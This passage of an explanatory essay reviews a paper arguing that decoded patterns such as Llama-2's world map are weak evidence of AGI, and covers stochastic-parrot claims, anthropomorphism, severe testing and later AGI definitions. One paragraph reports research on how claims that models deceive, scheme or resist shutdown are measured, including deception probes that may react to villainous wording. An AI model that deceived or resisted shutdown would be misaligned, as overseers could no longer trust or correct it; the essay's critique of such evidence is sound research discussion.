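The result applies to Llama-2 only by analogy. Altmeyer and colleagues tested FOMC-RoBERTa, a small classifier built for a narrow task, and did not run the test on Llama-2, whose map started the argument. A similar test for the map could use names that contain a place without referring to it. If the probe put the novelist Jack London in England, that would be equivalent to the inflation probe responding to hawks.

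### What counts as a parrot

H1 and H2 are named after stochastic parrots, so what the test can show depends on what the phrase means. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post from 2026, separates seven claims people make with the phrase. The crudest is that language models are Markov chains, which here means tables of how likely each word is to follow the words before it. Another is that their competence is brittle pattern-matching that collapses on unfamiliar inputs. Four others are that they lack the right internal process for reasoning, that they cannot revise beliefs, that they have no goals, and that nobody can hold them accountable for what they assert. The last is that they lack some non-computational ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul.

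The bird sentences are unfamiliar inputs that the probe gets wrong, so they bear mainly on the claim about brittleness. The post describes that claim as "ill" or dead for current models, which reason at expert level in research mathematics. A result from one small classifier is weak evidence about those models either way. The bird sentences cannot test the claims about accountability and consciousness, because no pattern of predictions could confirm or refute them.

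The test may even be evidence against the Markov chain version of the parrot claim. A system that tracked only which words go together should fairly easily distinguish hawks from consumer prices, because the words are different. To respond to "burgeoning hawk figures" as it does to rising prices, a model plausibly needs some general feature for rising quantities, which is an abstraction that this kind of parrot isn't supposed to have. The published medians can't settle this, because the hand-written sentences share so much phrasing with the price sentences that simple word matching could explain the response.

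The original 2021 definition of "stochastic parrot" fits the experiment poorly too, because FOMC-RoBERTa outputs one of three labels and doesn't recombine words. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* adds another meaning to the list, that a language model's words have no connection to things outside the text. Comparing one set of sentences with another can't test that. Margaret Mitchell, an author of the 2021 paper, has since limited the term to language models, excluding wider "AI systems".

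In *Spurious Sparks of AGI*, Altmeyer allows that perhaps nobody should take the parrot metaphor too literally. He concludes from the map that language models are very good at "memorizing and regurgitating" knowledge contained in text. On that reading, a model that only repeats memorised text could still pass the parrot test, because a well-memorised text about inflation wouldn't mention birds. Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that on plausible readings the parrot slogan implies no fundamental limit on cognition, and that this doesn't show current models have any cognition. If they are right, failing the test would tell us little about what language models can't do.

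### A stronger version of the test

The test is a good idea, and most of its problems have known solutions. Researchers would write all the sentences, or set a rule for generating them, before seeing any predictions. They would match the vocabulary and vary one thing at a time, so that prices, hawks, doves and rainfall each rise in some sentences and fall in otherwise identical ones. Using hundreds of sentences per group would take almost no extra effort.

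In place of a yes-or-no verdict they could report a ratio:

S = (prediction for rising birds − prediction for falling birds) / (prediction for rising prices − prediction for falling prices)

The baseline cancels out, so noise isn't needed. A value near 0 would mean that the probe responds specifically to prices, and a value near 1 that it responds to any increase. Altmeyer and colleagues' medians imply a value in between. *Software and data underlying the publication* (Altmeyer, Liem and colleagues, 2025) contains the sentences and their activations, so anyone can calculate this value for the original forty or so.

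The ratio would mean more if it were also computed for the original RoBERTa before fine-tuning, a copy with random weights, static word vectors and a large current model. If S fell steadily from word vectors to large models, that would be decent evidence that larger models separate the subject of a sentence from its phrasing. If S stayed the same, Altmeyer and colleagues would have a much stronger case than they have now.

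None of these comparisons would show whether a model uses what the probe finds. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations. They could shift the activations for neutral sentences along the probe's direction at a middle layer and check whether FOMC-RoBERTa's label changes to hawkish more often than it does after shifts of the same size in random directions. If it didn't, the bird result would be a fact about a regression that Altmeyer and colleagues fitted, with little bearing on how the model classifies sentences.

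## Why researchers over-read patterns, what the paper asks of them, and how it was received

Altmeyer and colleagues also try to explain why so many people take the map of the world as evidence of understanding. They argue that people see patterns even where there are none, and that AI research is "a perfect storm" for this habit because its products imitate people, hardly anyone can see how they work, and a lot of money depends on the results sounding impressive.

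### Why people see more than is there

The paper's review of the psychology starts with spurious correlation. People struggle to tell random sequences from non-random ones, and they forget that correlations also arise by chance. Even people with statistical training see causal relationships in randomly generated data. All of this may be true, but it doesn't explain the map well. A probe that predicts the coordinates of thousands of places outside its training data hasn't found a chance correlation. The correlation exists because writers mention nearby places together, and the dispute is over whether it is evidence of understanding.

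Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that aren't human, bears on that step more directly. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people read a story into the movements of abstract shapes. Altmeyer and colleagues rely mainly on a 2007 theory by Nicholas Epley and colleagues, which explains anthropomorphism by three factors. First, people draw on human experience to understand unfamiliar things because it comes to mind most easily. Second, lonely people have a motive to find company in objects. Third, people want to feel competent with the things around them, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Treating a machine they don't understand as a kind of person can make it feel predictable.

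Altmeyer and colleagues put most weight on the wish to feel competent. They extend it to AI experts, who must publish to get tenure and who work in a field where demand for machine-learning skills rose by more than 500% between 2010 and 2020. This mixes up two motives. In Epley's theory, the wish is to understand and predict a machine. Career pressure makes researchers want to look competent to colleagues and employers, and they may well oversell a result for that reason without seeing the model as humanlike. Researchers who can probe a model's internals also have ways to understand it other than seeing it as humanlike.

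The paper's account of confirmation bias is more convincing. People favour readings of the evidence that support what they already believe, whether or not they have a personal stake. One form of this bias is considering how likely a result is if a hypothesis is true, but not how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. This error is easy to make in AI research because papers often state no hypothesis except that the new system will beat the old one. Publishing adds pressure too, because top venues reward novelty and performance, preprints appear faster than anyone can read them, and social media influencers affect which ones people find and cite.

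Nearly all of this evidence concerns people in general, and none of it comes from watching AI researchers interpret probe results. The ICML version adds a 2024 experiment by Kloft and colleagues, which studied users of a system rather than people analysing one. Participants did better at a task when they wrongly believed that an AI was helping them, and describing the AI negatively did not remove the effect.

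The nearest thing to evidence about researchers comes from Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, who measured how often abstracts describe models in human terms. For each sentence about a model, they used RoBERTa to compare how probable "he" or "she" would be in place of the model's name with how probable "it" would be:

A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

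For example, if the two probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2, A would be about 0.4, and any value above zero counts as anthropomorphic. Among computer-science abstracts that mention a model, network or system, the share with at least one such sentence rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In a separate archive of language-processing research, interpretability was among the topics with the highest rates, so researchers who probe models seem to describe them in human terms more often than most. But this is only evidence about wording, since a researcher can write that a model "knows" where Paris is as shorthand and still interpret the R² correctly. It would be easy to test interpretation directly by showing researchers unlabelled maps decoded from trained networks, random networks and word vectors, and asking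 what each one shows.

Altmeyer and colleagues apply the psychology only to people who see too much in a model, but the same biases can also lead people to dismiss one. A researcher who has called language models parrots for years has as much reason to favour evidence for their view as one who expects AGI, and "it's only autocomplete" gives people the same feeling of understanding an opaque machine as "it's thinking" does. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser recalls that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after every advance, to keep the two apart. The hand-picked bird sentences show how easily a sceptic's expectations can influence a test too.

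### What the paper asks of researchers

The ICML version makes three recommendations. Researchers should write openly about the risk of bias and anthropomorphism when they interpret results, for instance in a limitations section. They should not draw conclusions about AGI without strong hypothesis tests. The field should define "intelligence" and "AGI" more precisely and work out in public how to measure them, with room for independent review and outside audits.

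The February 2024 preprint has no such list, but in it Altmeyer and colleagues already call for severe tests of any claim to humanlike intelligence and for red-teaming, in which the community organises attempts to break a claim. They also ask for care with words such as "emergence" and "learning", which have narrow meanings for specialists but suggest something human to everyone else. Both versions open and close with the norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton set out in 1942. Under these norms, scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, share their findings, keep self-interest out of their work, and suspend judgement until others have scrutinised the claim.

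Between February and May, Altmeyer and colleagues added the numbered list, in which they demand definitions and audits, along with two other proposals. The more ambitious one is to give scientists credit for contributions instead of authorship. They want researchers to treat findings like open-source software, where small fixes earn credit, bug reports count as useful work, and code has to pass tests before a project accepts it. They partly follow their own advice by listing who did what at the end of the paper. The idea has merits, but it is only loosely connected to claims about AGI, and a striking map would probably go viral under either system.

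The other addition places the burden of proof on anyone who makes strong claims about AGI. AGI is the "competing hypothesis" in the preprint and the "alternative hypothesis", as in a statistical test, in the May version. The null hypothesis in both is that a model's outputs are "merely the result of an algorithm integrating qualities from the data". But both hypotheses could be true at once, because a machine that could do every intellectual task a person can would still be an algorithm that had integrated qualities from its training data. No experiment could therefore decide between them. A usable pair of hypotheses would specify a particular ability and how well a system without it should be expected to score.

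### How much a result should count

A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Bayes' rule shows why severity matters:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if true) / P(result if false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds on a claim start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. One test gives a positive result with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. A positive result multiplies the odds by about 1.06, raising the probability only to 10.5%. A second test gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. A positive result on this test multiplies the odds by eight, raising the probability to 47%. Someone who considers only the case where the claim is true will pick the wrong test, because a true claim is more likely to pass the first. It would take 39 independent passes on the first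 test to match one pass on the second.

The untrained network and the bond yields suggest that decoding a meaningful pattern is a test of the first kind, because many systems without any understanding pass it. Altmeyer and colleagues are therefore right that a map should hardly change anyone's opinion about AGI. But their statement that such patterns "cannot be seen as evidence" holds only if the ratio is exactly 1. Finding no trace of geography in a model would surely count against the model being AGI, just as failing the first test in the example halves the odds. Whenever a failure counts against a claim, a pass must count at least slightly in its favour, because the probabilities of passing and failing add up to 1.

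The ratio also depends on how precisely people state the result and the claim. Llama-2's lead over static word vectors is decent evidence for the modest claim that it has learned more geography than those vectors contain, but almost no evidence for AGI.

### Later work

Neither Gurnee nor Tegmark appears to have replied to the paper directly. Altmeyer and colleagues don't seem to have returned to the argument either, though they deposited their code and results in a public archive in July 2025.

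Others have built on the paper, most fully Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, another ICML position paper. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, is one of its sixteen authors. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, such as the false impression that everyone agrees on what AGI is. They draw on the Delft paper most in describing the trap they call "Supercharging Bad Science", which includes the use of vague concepts. For instance, one group presented a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put Gurnee and Tegmark's "world model" in the same class. They also repeat the Delft complaint that machine-learning researchers present results as engineering achievements without saying what hypothesis they tested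 or what would have counted against it. They add that researchers confuse exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses, with confirmatory research, which tests them, and often write up what they found while exploring as if they had predicted it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for more than the Delft paper does. They want the field to drop AGI as its guiding goal and pursue many specific goals, chosen with input from more disciplines and communities. They argue against the view that AGI is a good goal that only needs better definitions. They grant that some attempts to define it, such as the levels of AGI that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, avoid part of the problem. But they say that people usually want AGI as a single unifying goal, which conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the word has so many associations that it will feed hype however carefully anyone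 defines it. If the field must have one overarching goal, they would make it benefiting people. The view they reject is close to Altmeyer and colleagues' third recommendation, so they disagree with one of the Delft paper's main proposals, though they make more use of its argument than anyone else.

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, first posted in 2025, arrive at similar norms without citing the Delft paper. They think language models extrapolate from training data, with the prompt influencing which parts they use, and consider dismissing models as parrots "just as counterproductive" as crediting them with humanlike reasoning. Their advice to reviewers is more concrete than a call for strong hypothesis tests. Reviewers should accept no strong claim about reasoning without at least one control in which familiar associations from the training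 data lead to the wrong answer. For example, a benchmark designer might change a few words so that a question looks the same but has the opposite answer. The bird sentences work in a similar way, keeping the phrasing and changing the subject. Bonial and colleagues also want researchers to report how much scores vary between wordings of a prompt and to publish failures.

Altmeyer and colleagues follow one of the norms they propose by saying that it would count against their account if a model still solved new problems when the prompt ruled out help from training data. Their evidence for the limits of language models is dated, though. On a test of recognising social blunders, the best models scored 0.4, compared with 0.82 for children aged 9 to 11, but those models were versions of Flan-T5, which Google released in 2022.

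Over-reading can also make models look dangerous. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, apply much the same standards to claims that models deceive, scheme or resist shutdown. They argue that probes for deception may instead react to villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary, and they test this with honest texts that share such features. They also rescored one set of model outputs with different automated judges and cut-offs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Unlike Altmeyer and colleagues, they vary the standard with the claim, requiring less support for a claim about what a model does than for one about what inside the model causes it. This seems a better rule than placing the whole burden of proof on one side, especially where wrongly dismissing a danger would be harmful.

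### What claims about AGI rest on now

Claims about AGI in late 2026 hardly mention latent patterns. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. In its launch announcement, OpenAI cited professional work, software engineering, contributions to long-standing open problems in mathematics, and a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Within days, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. It said that a stronger unreleased model had produced the proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. In early 2024, Altmeyer and colleagues had judged AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems, "still far from AGI", noting that programs had been proving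 theorems in Euclidean geometry, a closed system, since the 1950s. That judgement was fair for one narrow system, but the reasoning doesn't apply to models that solve open problems and also do professional work.

The argument about probes can't settle claims like these, which rest on what models do, but the norms on definition and testing still apply. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Results also depend on how a test is run. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, covers a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that a model has to explore without instructions. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score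 would not prove AGI. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, goes further and says that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

Researchers have since produced some of the definitions that the Delft paper asked for. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Tegmark and Marcus, who took opposite sides in the argument over the map, are both co-authors. The definition divides cognition into ten areas, following a standard theory of human intelligence, and gives each 10% of the score. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the areas lets strength in one hide a complete absence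 in another. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would get 90%. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, GPT-5 would get zero.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to what Altmeyer and colleagues had in mind. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), they propose testing systems on private tasks that cover ten faculties, with an independent third party auditing the tasks and results, and comparing the scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so a decoded map would not count for or against the system.

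Brockman and Huang used none of these definitions, which supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' doubt that better definitions will make people use the term more carefully. Companies also have reasons to prefer their own definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Still, outsiders can check AGI claims against published definitions and tests. The AGI Society did this when it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's imitation game.
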